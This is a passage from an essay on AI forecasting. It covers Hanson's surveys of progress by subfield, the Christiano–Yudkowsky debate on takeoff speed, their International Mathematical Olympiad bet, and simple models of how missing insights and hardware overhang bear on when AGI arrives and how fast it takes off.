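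Hanson's timelines became much longer. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he described asking people who had worked in a subfield of AI for twenty years how far it had come in that time, as a share of the distance from where it started to human-level ability. He defined each subfield as people had conceived of it twenty years earlier, so that nobody could pick out only the areas that had done well. He and a few colleagues at a conference on probability in AI said 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At 5% every twenty years, the remaining 95% would take another 380 years, and at 10%, the remainder would take 180. He concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe many centuries.

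He kept asking people until 2017. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* collects the answers, and the table shows a selection. The last column extrapolates each answer, assuming a constant pace.

| Researcher and year | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Acceleration | Further years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
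| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | 0 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Yes | Over 1,980 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | Yes, in the last five years | 180 |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | Yes, in the last five years | 380 |

Hanson argued in his book *The Age of Em* that at this rate half of the subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human level. A broadly capable AI would probably take even longer, because it would need human-level ability in most of them.

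The weak point of Hanson's estimate is its assumption that progress continues at a constant pace. None of the people he asked in 2012 had noticed acceleration, but in 2015 and 2016 three respondents said that their subfields had sped up in the previous two to five years. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) compares his poll with a larger 2016 survey of AI researchers. Among those who answered the question about pace, 44% reported acceleration in Hanson's poll and 67% in the larger survey. Extending the answers at a constant pace puts HLAI about 372 years away based on his poll and 36 based on the larger survey, so the method is very sensitive to who is asked.

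Researchers also give much earlier dates when asked directly when human-level AI will arrive. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* offers one possible reason, which is that people who say "5%" may be picturing exponential growth. Something that has reached 5% of its target and doubles every four years will reach 100% in about 17 years, rather than the 380 years that linear extrapolation gives. Hanson trusts his own question more because, he told AI Impacts, people think about the distant future in broad, overconfident terms, while a researcher who has struggled with one problem for twenty years knows the obstacles. He also said that survey dates for human-level AI and for the loss of most jobs are inconsistent by about a factor of two.

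This calculation doesn't use lumpiness, but lumpiness does affect how Hanson spreads probability around the result, as he explained in the same interview. If the average wait for AGI is 200 years and AGI depends on one discovery that could come at any time, the chance is 1 in 200 every year, or about 5% over the next decade. If progress is instead the sum of many small steps, AGI might take 10% more or less time than expected, and the chance that it arrives in the next decade is close to zero. So for Hanson, disbelief in key insights supports both a gradual takeoff and great confidence that AGI won't come early, though his central date comes from the poll.

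At the time of the debate, Yudkowsky used the insight premise to support only his takeoff forecast. It left him very uncertain about when AGI would arrive, which could be within a few years or after a long wait. By 2019 at least, Hanson was using the premise for both forecasts. His reasoning suggests that people who believe AGI needs only a few key insights should think a surprisingly early arrival more likely, but should not necessarily expect AGI early on average.

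### Who won, after large language models?

In 2023, LessWrong users scored the debate's predictions and disagreed about the result, though some of the questions were easy. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc would lead nowhere and that AI would come before brain emulations. Hanson was right that AI designs would become more alike as the field matured. Most leading systems came to use the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with images and speech as well as text.

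Hanson was also more accurate about computing power. He said in 2011 that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer of that year, or possibly one from 1996. The current boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition system whose builders used graphics chips to train a far larger neural network than they could have otherwise. Much of the progress since then has come from training on more and more chips.

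The scorers disagreed about whether insight or content mattered more. Some thought language models supported Hanson, because the models learn from a large fraction of everything people have written and because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred small ways. Others replied that the transformer is a very simple idea, and that nearly everything separating GPT-4 from GPT-3 is computing power plus at most a couple of real insights. One commenter imagined sending either today's chips or today's research papers back to 2008, and thought the papers would speed up progress more because people then didn't have the algorithms to make good use of so many chips.

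Each man seems to have been right about a different part of the dispute. Yudkowsky expected a compact, general design to learn many unrelated subjects and take in human knowledge directly from the Internet, which is roughly what language models do. This is hard to reconcile with Hanson's picture of thousands of modules that people build and improve separately. But Hanson also said that future AI's abilities would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", and a transformer without its training data can do almost nothing.

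Takeoff depends most on whether knowing the design puts one team far ahead, and knowing the transformer's design didn't. Google researchers published the idea in 2017, other companies adopted it, and all of them still had to gather the data and pay for the chips. This is some evidence for Hanson's forecast, even though the design turned out simpler than he expected. But one company could still find a new insight and keep it secret, and it would have a larger hardware overhang to exploit than in 2008.

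Hanson's dates have proved much less accurate. In 2016, Kautz's answer implied that computers would need another 180 years to reach human level in language. Within a decade, language models could write fluent essays, translate, and answer questions on almost any subject. Most of this progress came from larger training runs and many small improvements, without a new key insight at every stage. Even if Hanson is right that progress consists of small steps, that is little reason to expect AGI late unless the steps also come slowly.

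## How did Christiano and Yudkowsky connect the date of AGI with the speed of takeoff?

Christiano needed fewer assumptions than Hanson to argue for a slow takeoff. Hanson expected a mind to consist of thousands of parts that many teams would improve separately. Christiano disagreed with many of Hanson's detailed claims and thought they distracted from a simpler argument, that people trying to build useful AI will build a fairly useful one before they build an overwhelming one. He made this argument in his February 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote section-by-section objections to it in an online chat, and he and Christiano then debated them. Other researchers joined over the following weeks.

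### A slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano wanted to know what the world will look like just before the first extremely powerful AI. He expected weaker AI to have transformed the economy by then. He thought people who expect a fast takeoff picture a world much like that of 2018, except that one team is about to gain a decisive advantage. His measure for distinguishing these two worlds is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. He expected AI that raises growth to about 50% a year to arrive years before AI that raises it to 100%.

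Christiano believed that a fast takeoff by this measure would be more abrupt than anything in economic history. But AI Impacts found apparent precedents in estimates of world output between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, when output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano conceded the mistake, although he was sceptical of the figures, which depend heavily on guesses about ancient population.

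Christiano's argument has two steps. First, before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one. Second, the slightly worse AI would already change the world almost as much, with growth nearly as fast and military power nearly as great. He supported the second step by pointing to investors' self-interest. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much to train one that would merely transform it, and made huge profits for those six months.

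This argument fails if general intelligence depends on one missing discovery, a secret sauce. The last AI without it may then be nearly useless, and spending half the money would not produce half the discovery. Christiano replied that technologies rarely work like this. He said that past AI applications, which he considered the closest analogy to AGI, had a "relatively small loading on key-insights", meaning that a few big ideas explained little of their performance. He asked people who expect a fast takeoff for their best historical examples.

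He also doubted that crossing a threshold would produce a jump in usefulness. Suppose that at some point AI becomes universal, able to learn anything given enough time. If universality is very valuable, designers will accept a slow or expensive AI to get it as early as possible. The first universal AI would then be weak and improve from there.

Yudkowsky gave many examples, including the atomic bomb, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, AlphaGo, the transformer and, above all, humans and chimpanzees. He also cited AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which astonished researchers in the field. AlphaFold 2 shows one team getting well ahead, but it is a poor example of a single key insight, because by Yudkowsky's own account it combined many ideas that only DeepMind knew how to put together. On universality, Yudkowsky agreed that the first general AI might be cruder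 than a chimpanzee's brain. But somebody could then run it on a hundred times as many chips, and he saw nothing in the essay to guarantee that the economy would have four years to double first.

Christiano's view allows for some large insights. He said in later comments that a new approach usually starts out worse than the existing one and takes work to catch up, and that in a field that matters, people notice and invest well before the new approach overtakes the old. His examples were solar power, digital computers, early cars and deep learning (training neural networks with many layers). So he and Yudkowsky could agree on how many insights AGI still needs but disagree about takeoff, because they disagree about how good the first system built on an insight will be and how many people will be paying attention.

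### The chimpanzee argument

Chimpanzee and human brains are very similar, and humans emerged quickly by the standards of evolution, yet only humans have done things like build nuclear power stations and fly to the Moon. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, an observer's summary of the debate, describes what Yudkowsky and others infer from this: there may be a secret sauce for intelligence, and whoever gets it can advance very quickly. An AI lab might likewise make a modest change to an unimpressive system and end up with a very general one.

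Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for living as chimpanzees, not for being useful. The trait that a process selects for tends to improve smoothly, while other traits can change abruptly as a side effect. Humans are better than chimpanzees at the things chimpanzees have to do, but the margin is less startling than the margin in usefulness. Engineers will select for usefulness from the start. If evolution had done the same, chimpanzees would presumably have been much more useful, and the step to humans would have looked smaller.

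He added that how strongly the gap suggests intelligence is special depends on how probable Christiano's explanation of it is. Suppose someone thinks the explanation has a 50% chance of being right if intelligence is an ordinary technology. Then there was at least a 50% chance of seeing such a gap even if intelligence is ordinary, so seeing it can no more than double the odds that intelligence is special. If the explanation had only a 10% chance, the gap could raise those odds as much as tenfold. Yudkowsky complained that theories which explain away the few awkward facts often deserve a low probability to begin with.

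Yudkowsky agreed that engineers and evolution have different aims, and that progress should look at least somewhat different when people aim for generality. But evolution adds a fairly small number of genes at a time, he argued, and it selected human ancestors for chipping stone handaxes and outwitting one another. The resulting brains could also do nuclear physics and metallurgy. So there must be small design changes that lead to very wide generality, whatever evolution was selecting for, and engineers could come across one too. In his view, Christiano had given reasons why AI might go differently and then treated smooth progress as the default, without working out what the human case implies for AI.

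The human case shows that such a change is possible, but not that engineers will find it before less general AI has transformed the economy. Christiano's forecast depends on which comes first. Yudkowsky allowed that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, absorbs shallow patterns from huge datasets far faster than evolution produces genes. He thought this might make progress smoother than it was in evolution, at least for systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but he didn't think anyone knew that it would stay smooth.

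*Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits Christiano's reply into two claims, either of which could be false even if the other is true. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for the ability to accumulate culture all along. The second is that AI developers will keep selecting for whatever makes their systems more capable. Nobody can rerun evolution to test the first claim. The second seems more secure because developers have strong commercial reasons to do this, though they can only select for abilities they know how to measure.

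Culture may also account for much of the gap. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who took part in the 2021 discussions, summarised the gradualist position as the view that human brains merely got good enough for knowledge to accumulate, and the accumulated culture then built spaceships. Christiano guessed that humans were smart enough to take off over a few hundred thousand years, roughly the time evolution needed to improve their brains noticeably. If humans had taken off much more slowly, a smarter descendant would have overtaken them, and if they had been much faster, a less intelligent ancestor would have taken off first. By the same reasoning, he expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was improving about as fast as they could improve it, with its impact doubling in about a year rather than in weeks.

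One version of the argument was harder for Christiano to answer. A commenter on his essay pointed out that an average person's brain is about as big as that of the mathematician John von Neumann, who was vastly better at science and technology. Christiano said his reply still applied but was weaker, since evolution came closer to selecting for technical talent in humans than in chimpanzees. He then tried an analogy with running. He found figures suggesting that an exceptionally fast runner is about 50% faster than an average one, and that engineers had taken around eight years to raise the land speed record by 50%. If information technology improves ten times as fast as cars, the equivalent gain would take less than one year. This was quicker than he expected, and he admitted that the analogy had started to look worse to him once it undermined his point. The calculation is flimsy, but it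 suggests that even steady engineering might take AI from ordinary ability to genius within a year.

### Most of the ideas, little of the impact

Yudkowsky mainly objected to the assumption that a slightly worse AI would have only a slightly smaller effect on the world. An AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights might have less than 95% of the intelligence, and one with 95% of the intelligence might have less than 10% of the impact. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the planet. He asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. He added that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that no other primate can drive a car with only ten times the human accident rate.

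Yudkowsky's examples of Amazon and Bitcoin are weaker than they look. Customers gather around whichever shop or currency is already ahead, so a rival with almost the same technology can end up with almost no users. A slightly worse AI is more like Amazon a year or two earlier, which had slightly worse technology and somewhat smaller sales. Yudkowsky's example of the first nuclear reactor is stronger, because its discontinuity came from physics rather than from customers' choices. An hour before it reached criticality, the reactor was almost critical but produced hardly any power. This supports his argument only if AI has a similar threshold.

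Christiano replied that his claim was about what earlier systems could do, and that he had no strong view about how much of the technology they would contain. He argued that if some AI could go from modest to overwhelming in a day, then years earlier there would have been one that could do it in a month, and that earlier AI would have taken off instead.

Christiano expected big jumps mainly in fields where few people are working. He said AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go because a large laboratory took over a problem that individual programmers had been working on, and even then the jump equaled only a few years of progress. The Wright brothers worked on aircraft before there was much money in them. But Christiano expected AGI to be one of the most crowded and expensive fields in the world by the time it was near, with all the easy improvements already made.

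Yudkowsky thought that even a crowded field could have neglected approaches. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a secret, something people could find out but few have. Yudkowsky said that, on Christiano's view, nobody can spend $1 billion on the path that really leads to AGI before someone else has spent $100 million on it, because everyone will know which path that is. Yudkowsky could imagine such a world, but he thought the history of technology more often involved somebody departing from the approach that was getting most of the money.

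A commenter on the 2021 discussions made a related objection, that Christiano's prediction depends on how broadly one defines a field. In 1903, a fair number of people were working on flight if balloons and airships count, but very few were if only heavier-than-air machines do. After a surprise, someone can always say that the successful technique was a small field of its own. Christiano replied that some start-ups do make sudden, unpredictable progress towards an important technical goal, but he thought they accounted for a very small share of all technological progress.

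A secret in Thiel's sense is a key insight that most investors have missed. The premise about key insights matters most to Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement when it concerns such secrets, though again it is only weak evidence about the date of AGI.

### Does slow takeoff bring AI's effects sooner?

Christiano argued in the essay that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world sooner, though the name suggests the impact comes later. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2045 either way. Life may look fairly normal until 2044 if takeoff is fast, but if it is slow, weaker AI might be overturning the economy by 2038, six years earlier.

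Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous because it treats the date of superintelligence as fixed, when that date depends on what one believes about how intelligence improves. In his experience, people who expected a slow takeoff usually expected large effects to come later, counting from 2021. For instance, one person might expect superintelligence in 2035 after a fast takeoff, and another in 2045 after a slow one. If the first expects upheaval from about 2034 and the second from about 2038, the person who believes in slow takeoff still expects to have more time.

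Christiano and Yudkowsky can both be right because they make different comparisons. Christiano holds the endpoint fixed and varies the path to it, as a single forecaster reasonably might. Yudkowsky compares the forecasts that different people make. If he was right about those people, short timelines still usually go with fast-takeoff forecasts, despite Christiano's argument.

### From an early date to a fast takeoff

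In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's prediction would change if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said the prediction would have been wrong if this meant something like a Dyson sphere, a vast structure built to capture the Sun's energy, but not if things only felt crazy. Yudkowsky then asked about a case in which things feel crazy in the AI field in 2025 and the world ends less than four years later, before the economy has doubled. Christiano replied that some important assumptions behind his forecast would then have failed, and that he would no longer trust it much.

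One of Christiano's assumptions was that spending would reach trillions of dollars before AGI, making the field too crowded for one team to leap ahead. He estimated that the world was spending around $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. If AGI came early, spending might not have grown that much yet, or might have grown all at once. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if investment jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

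Yudkowsky also associated an earlier AGI with a faster takeoff. He expected, "especially for nearer timelines", that no earlier version of the decisive AI would have earned a trillion dollars. If AI became widespread enough to produce 10% economic growth in a year, he would take it as a sign that Christiano's scenario was coming true, partly because it would mean AGI hadn't arrived sooner. But he wasn't committed to an early date. When asked whether he would be surprised if AI was a big deal in ten years but AGI still hadn't arrived, he said only mildly.

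Kokotajlo stated the inference most fully, in a comment on the discussions. If AGI arrives in 2030, Christiano's view implies that the world economy should double over 2025 to 2028 and again in 2029. Growth should therefore probably have been accelerating already when Kokotajlo wrote in the early 2020s, but it wasn't and didn't seem about to. AGI within ten years was thus in tension with slow takeoff, and people who noticed this had to become less confident in one or the other. Kokotajlo thought that Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who had built an influential model of AI timelines, mostly gave up the early date, while he mostly gave up slow takeoff.

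An invented example shows how this can make people disagree more. Two forecasters at first treat date and speed as unrelated. One is fairly confident of a slow takeoff, and the other is fairly confident that AGI will come soon. Both then realise that early AGI with a slow takeoff is impossible, so they redistribute the probability they had given it among the remaining combinations, in proportion to how likely they already thought each one was.

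| Forecaster | AGI soon, at first | AGI soon, afterwards | Fast takeoff, at first | Fast takeoff, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident of slow takeoff | 40% | 12% | 20% | 29% |
| Confident of early AGI | 80% | 67% | 50% | 83% |

The first forecaster now expects AGI late and a slow takeoff, and the second expects AGI soon and a fast one. A survey of many such people would find that short timelines go with fast-takeoff forecasts, although neither forecaster has any opinion about key insights. The pattern would also remain among people who agree about key insights, as we would expect from the earlier test if people infer one forecast from the other. The real disagreement was less extreme. In comments on the 2021 discussions, Christiano gave a fast takeoff a probability of about 30%, and Kokotajlo gave it 70%.

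This inference works only if takeoff is measured by world output rather than, as Bostrom measures it, by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Kokotajlo thinks world output is a poor measure because growth may speed up only after AI has made it too late for people to influence the outcome.

In 2023 Christiano tried to tie the disagreement to something observable, the annual revenue of general AI systems. He assumed that in a fast takeoff this revenue would reach somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion before growth became explosive, and he spread the probability evenly over those six factors of ten. He guessed that revenue would reach about $1 billion that year. That would cover two of the six factors without explosive growth, ruling out a third of the possible fast takeoffs, so the odds should shift towards slow takeoff by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion the factor would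 be three. A 30% chance of fast takeoff would therefore fall to about 22% at $1 billion and 12.5% at $100 billion.

A commenter who expected a fast takeoff rejected the calculation. He didn't consider language models to be early versions of AGI, so he thought his view implied nothing about their revenue, just as the conservation of energy doesn't determine how quickly a radioactive substance decays. Christiano answered that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must at least believe that weaker AI won't transform the world first. He said the most realistic way to believe this without predicting anything about existing systems was to have very short timelines for other reasons, so that weaker AI wouldn't have time to transform the world before AGI arrived. If the commenter expected AGI within ten years, he said, most of their disagreement would be about timelines.

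An early date can also be evidence against an abrupt takeoff. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who took part in the 2021 discussions, thought the crucial question was whether AGI would involve something as new as nuclear physics was to people who knew only gunpowder. He guessed that it would not, and was particularly confident of this if timelines are short. The sooner AGI arrives, the less time there is for such a discovery, and the more AGI has to resemble existing AI. Shah's inference is compatible with Kokotajlo's, which is about the economy. Someone could accept both and expect early AGI to emerge smoothly from present methods, but too quickly for world output to double first.

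Recent AI progress can affect takeoff forecasts in the same way as assuming an early date for AGI. A later commenter on LessWrong said that recent progress made a fast takeoff, by Christiano's definition, look more likely because it made timelines look shorter. The commenter was replying to a claim that the world was already in the early stages of a slow takeoff.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find anything they could bet on before the end of the world. In the comments on the bet they eventually made, Yudkowsky listed events he thought were more likely under Christiano's forecast than his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years or a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano was willing to bet on economic growth, and wrote under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he gave at least a 25% chance to four consecutive years of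 automation-driven growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was ending.

They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the most prestigious mathematics competition for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or higher, which Christiano treated as 16%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, because he had thought it twice as likely. If none did, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, because he had thought that outcome only slightly more likely than Yudkowsky had (92% versus 84%).

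In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six IMO problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that only Google had officially entered and that the IMO certified its result. About 8% of human contestants win gold, according to Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), traders in prediction markets had thought an AI gold that year unlikely. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet.

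Christiano had said in advance that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. A single result would therefore move him toward both shorter timelines and a faster takeoff. The second change implies that he thought gold was about 2.3 times as likely in worlds headed for a hard takeoff as in other worlds. His reason was that a gold would suggest that takeoff depends on engineering effort and social facts, such as who decides to try, rather than on gradual, smooth scaling. If a determined team can get results years ahead of schedule, that is a reason to expect both earlier AGI and more sudden progress, whether or not the team had a key insight.

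But Christiano also warned that the bet was mostly a test of his hunches about a field he had never worked in. There was hardly any trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in AI that proves theorems, so a jump there wouldn't refute his claim that crowded fields progress smoothly. People could also take Yudkowsky's side of the bet without sharing his theory. One commenter wanted to take it for different reasons and believed that most people in deep learning would put the probability even higher than 16%, which made Christiano uneasy. Another thought that doubling Yudkowsky's credibility over one such question would be far too much, and suggested an increase closer to 5%.

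The way the AIs won gold further weakens the case for a hard takeoff. Google DeepMind had scored 28 the year before, so it improved by solving one more problem, using a more general method and less time. Christiano had said that silver wouldn't surprise him, and that he would update less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems. Neither company's model solved the sixth problem, which his rules would normally count as the hardest. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) concluded that the medals are weak evidence about progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved.

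There was some evidence for Yudkowsky's picture too. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company's result came from a small team and a research idea few had believed in. OpenAI used a general-purpose language model without tools, rather than a system built for the Olympiad. That sounds a little like a secret in Thiel's sense. But Google got the same score in the same contest with what Brown described as a somewhat different approach, so if OpenAI had found a key insight, it didn't put the company ahead.

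The bet showed that Christiano had been too pessimistic about a date. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, had been too pessimistic as well. In 2021 he predicted that by July 2025 AI would score only 30% on MATH, a set of much easier problems, and he thought other people were too optimistic. Repeated surprises like these are a good reason to shorten timelines. They matter for takeoff forecasts mainly through Kokotajlo's inference that the sooner AGI comes, the less time weaker AI has to transform the economy.

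### Has takeoff already started?

After the Olympiad results, one reader of the bet admitted to having lost track of which underlying models led to the disagreement. The reader also recalled that people seemed to treat long timelines and smooth takeoff as one view because Christiano seemed to believe in both. This is only one person's memory, but it fits the earlier point about deference, since people who trusted Christiano could have taken both forecasts from him.

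More recently, participants in a LessWrong discussion disagreed about what had happened since Christiano's essay. One thought takeoff had begun before AGI, contrary to the older view that it would start with AGI, because AI was already better than most people in some areas and was speeding up programming and mathematics. Another pointed out that Christiano had predicted AI would transform the world before AGI arrived, and saw no discernible effect on world output. This participant didn't expect AGI soon, but thought that anyone who did should expect what Christiano would call a fast takeoff.

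If the world economy grew by about 3% in each of 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028 to double over those four years. Someone who expects AI to double world output in 2029 alone must therefore expect either such rapid growth beforehand or a fast takeoff.

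## Does needing only a few key insights imply both an early date and a fast takeoff?

Hanson pointed out that a single missing discovery could come in any year, whereas a long series of small steps takes roughly as long as people expect. To see what this implies for both forecasts, suppose AGI needs N more insights, and researchers find them one after another at an average rate of r a year. Each insight adds the same amount of capability and works as soon as someone finds it. The chance of finding the next one stays the same however long the search has lasted, and computing power is never the limit. These assumptions are unrealistic, so the numbers illustrate the logic and are not forecasts.

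### The arithmetic of remaining insights

In this model, AGI takes N/r years on average, where N is the number of insights still needed and r is the average number found per year. The last insight supplies 1/N of the capability missing today. Finding two insights at a rate of about one per decade takes 20 years on average, as does finding twenty at about one per year.

| Insights missing | Found per year | Average wait | Chance of AGI within 5 years | Chance of waiting over 40 years | Share of the missing capability that comes with the last insight |
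|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 20 years | 9% | 9% | 50% |
| 20 | 1 | 20 years | Under one in a million | 0.02% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 years | 39% | 2% | 100% |

If two insights are missing instead of twenty, the last one adds ten times as much capability, but the average date is the same. The date is also much harder to predict, because lucky and unlucky waits tend to cancel out over twenty discoveries but much less over two. The belief that few insights are missing therefore supports a fast takeoff, but it only widens the range of dates, making very early and very late arrivals both more likely.

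Most forecasters state a median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not. Needing fewer insights brings the median forward a little, from just under 20 years with twenty insights missing to about 17 with two. The rate of discovery has a larger effect. If the two insights arrived at a rate of one every five years instead of one a decade, the median would fall to about eight years.

To get an early date, a forecaster must also assume that very few insights are left or that they come quickly. If only one is missing and the pace is the same one a decade, the chance of AGI within five years is 39%, more than four times the chance if two are missing.

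The number of missing insights also affects how much a forecaster learns by waiting. If twenty are missing and researchers find ten, the expected wait halves. If one is missing, the expected wait is ten years, and ten years pass without it, the expected wait is still ten years, though in practice she would begin to suspect that the pace was slower than she had thought. So someone who believes one last insight is missing has no obvious reason to move her date earlier when existing systems improve, unless the improvement convinces her that nothing is missing.

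### Few in total, or few left

"AGI needs only a few key insights" can mean that general intelligence takes few insights in total, or that few of them are left to find. The size of the last step depends on the total, and the date depends on the number left and on the pace of discovery. Here are four combinations, using the same model:

| Insights in total | Still missing | Found per year | Average wait | Last step, as a share of the whole |
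|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.1 | 40 years | 20% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 years | 20% |
| 500 | 400 | 10 | 40 years | 0.2% |
| 500 | 100 | 10 | 10 years | 0.2% |

Only someone who thinks that intelligence takes five insights and that researchers already have four would expect both an early date and a large final step. Someone who agrees with Hanson that progress consists of hundreds of small steps could still expect AGI in ten years if she thinks most of them are behind us. Someone who thinks five great discoveries are enough could expect AGI in 40 years, followed by a very abrupt takeoff.

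Yudkowsky seems to have moved from one of these positions towards another. In 2011 he guessed that about ten insights were missing, each the size of Pearl's work on causality. In a 2023 TED talk, he guessed that superintelligence would take zero to two more breakthroughs the size of the transformer. The two sizes may not be comparable, but someone who thinks AGI needs only a few insights can lower her count of those still missing, and so expect AGI sooner, without changing her mind about takeoff.

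A survey could test whether this premise explains why the two forecasts go together by checking whether the link between them disappears among people who agree on the premise. It would have to ask separately how many insights AGI needs in total and how many remain. Asking only whether AGI "needs a few key insights" would group people who expect it in 10 years with people who expect it in 40.

### How much the last insight adds

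The model adds insights together, but the parts of a machine often depend on one another. If a system needs all of twenty insights before it does anything useful, the twentieth produces the whole jump in usefulness, even if that insight is small. *Secret sauce for intelligence* has a separate term for this, a "missing gear", meaning a minor design change that completes the system. So takeoff could be abrupt even if Hanson is right that research advances in small pieces.

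People might also discover a big insight and then spend years tinkering before it works well, in which case takeoff would be gradual even if N = 1. Weak hardware would also make takeoff gradual. Suppose the last insight needs 1,000 times more computing power than anyone has, and available computing power doubles every two years. Hardware would then take about 20 years to catch up, and AI would improve gradually over that time.

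Takeoff can also require its own insights. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay from Google DeepMind, lists four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models with more data, new technological paradigms, better coordination between AI agents, and AI that improves itself. If superintelligence takes two insights beyond those needed for AGI, and insights keep arriving once a decade, takeoff lasts 20 years on average by Bostrom's measure. To predict a fast takeoff, someone who believes in a few large insights must also assume that they all come before AGI, or that AGI will find the rest quickly.

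### The hardware overhang

The model also leaves out the growth in computing power while researchers are still looking for the missing insight. Suppose again that computing power doubles every two years, and that the insight would let today's largest data centre run one human-level AI. The largest data centre at the time could run 32 of them if the insight comes in ten years, and about 1,000 if it comes in 20. In the second case, a company might go from no artificial researchers to a thousand as soon as it had working software.

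Hardware overhang therefore pairs fast takeoffs with late dates, rather than with the usual early ones. Altman has used this reasoning to argue for building AGI soon. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes him as saying that shorter timelines are more likely to bring a slower takeoff because there would be "less of a compute overhang". The post adds that a new chip technology or a sudden rush of investment could make computing power jump. Regulation could create an overhang too. If governments banned large training runs for ten years while chip factories kept working, developers would have ten years' worth of unused chips when the ban ended.

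A commenter on the post objected that hardware doesn't have to grow steadily. Chipmaking depends on a fragile supply chain that runs through several countries, so governments might find hardware easier to slow than software.

The overhang might also be large enough already. AI companies have spent enormous sums on data centres to train and run language models. If AI based on a new insight needed only a small part of that capacity, the insight could cause an abrupt takeoff next year, and waiting another decade would make the takeoff only slightly faster. Later dates go with faster takeoffs only if the new kind of AI could use far more computing power than exists now.

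### Is anything missing at all?

Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, responded to Yudkowsky's "zero to two" by describing two worlds and arguing that needing zero key insights is enormously different from needing one or more.

In the first, developers have already found everything they need. They train transformers on Internet text, then improve them with practice on problems that a computer can mark and with data from smarter models. Scaling this up eventually produces AGI. AI progresses from doing the work of an intern to that of a junior developer, and then to that of a head of research. Tyre thought the last part of this progression might take only months or weeks inside an AI company, but each model would be only somewhat better than the one before. The process would also require a huge industrial effort, which governments could see and regulate.

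In the second world, language models become superhuman in many fields but can't carry out the whole process of open-ended discovery until somebody thinks of an essential missing piece. The first AGI would combine that piece with the strengths language models already have, including their speed, enormous working memory and knowledge of almost every subject. Tyre called this a "cognitive capability overhang". The new system might be as crude compared with its successors as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, is compared with later language models, and still be the most capable being on Earth. The world could go from useful but limited AI tools to superintelligence in hours or days.

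This jump is much larger than 1/N, because the last insight makes all the existing abilities more useful. But such a jump requires the new piece to work well with language models almost immediately. One person who replied to Tyre doubted this, because new approaches usually start as poor versions that bring some improvement, and people then refine them. Their example was reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. These were arguably the largest publicly known breakthrough of the preceding year and a half, yet progress through that period looked smooth. OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023 but didn't release its first reasoning model, o1, until September 2024.

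The same person thought that companies make progress smoother by testing ideas on small models first, although infrequent large training runs can make it less smooth. He gave about a 10% chance that a breakthrough would take AI from well below "very powerful" to very powerful in around a month. He gave about 40% to a milder possibility, in which very powerful AI arrives while a new approach, less than a year old, is making progress substantially faster. A new insight can therefore speed up progress without causing a sudden jump.

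Tyre's two worlds also affect how one person's forecasts of date and speed fit together. Suppose a forecaster thinks zero, one and two missing insights are equally likely. If none is missing, she expects larger models to reach AGI within five years, and otherwise she expects one insight a decade. Her chance of AGI within five years is then about 49%:

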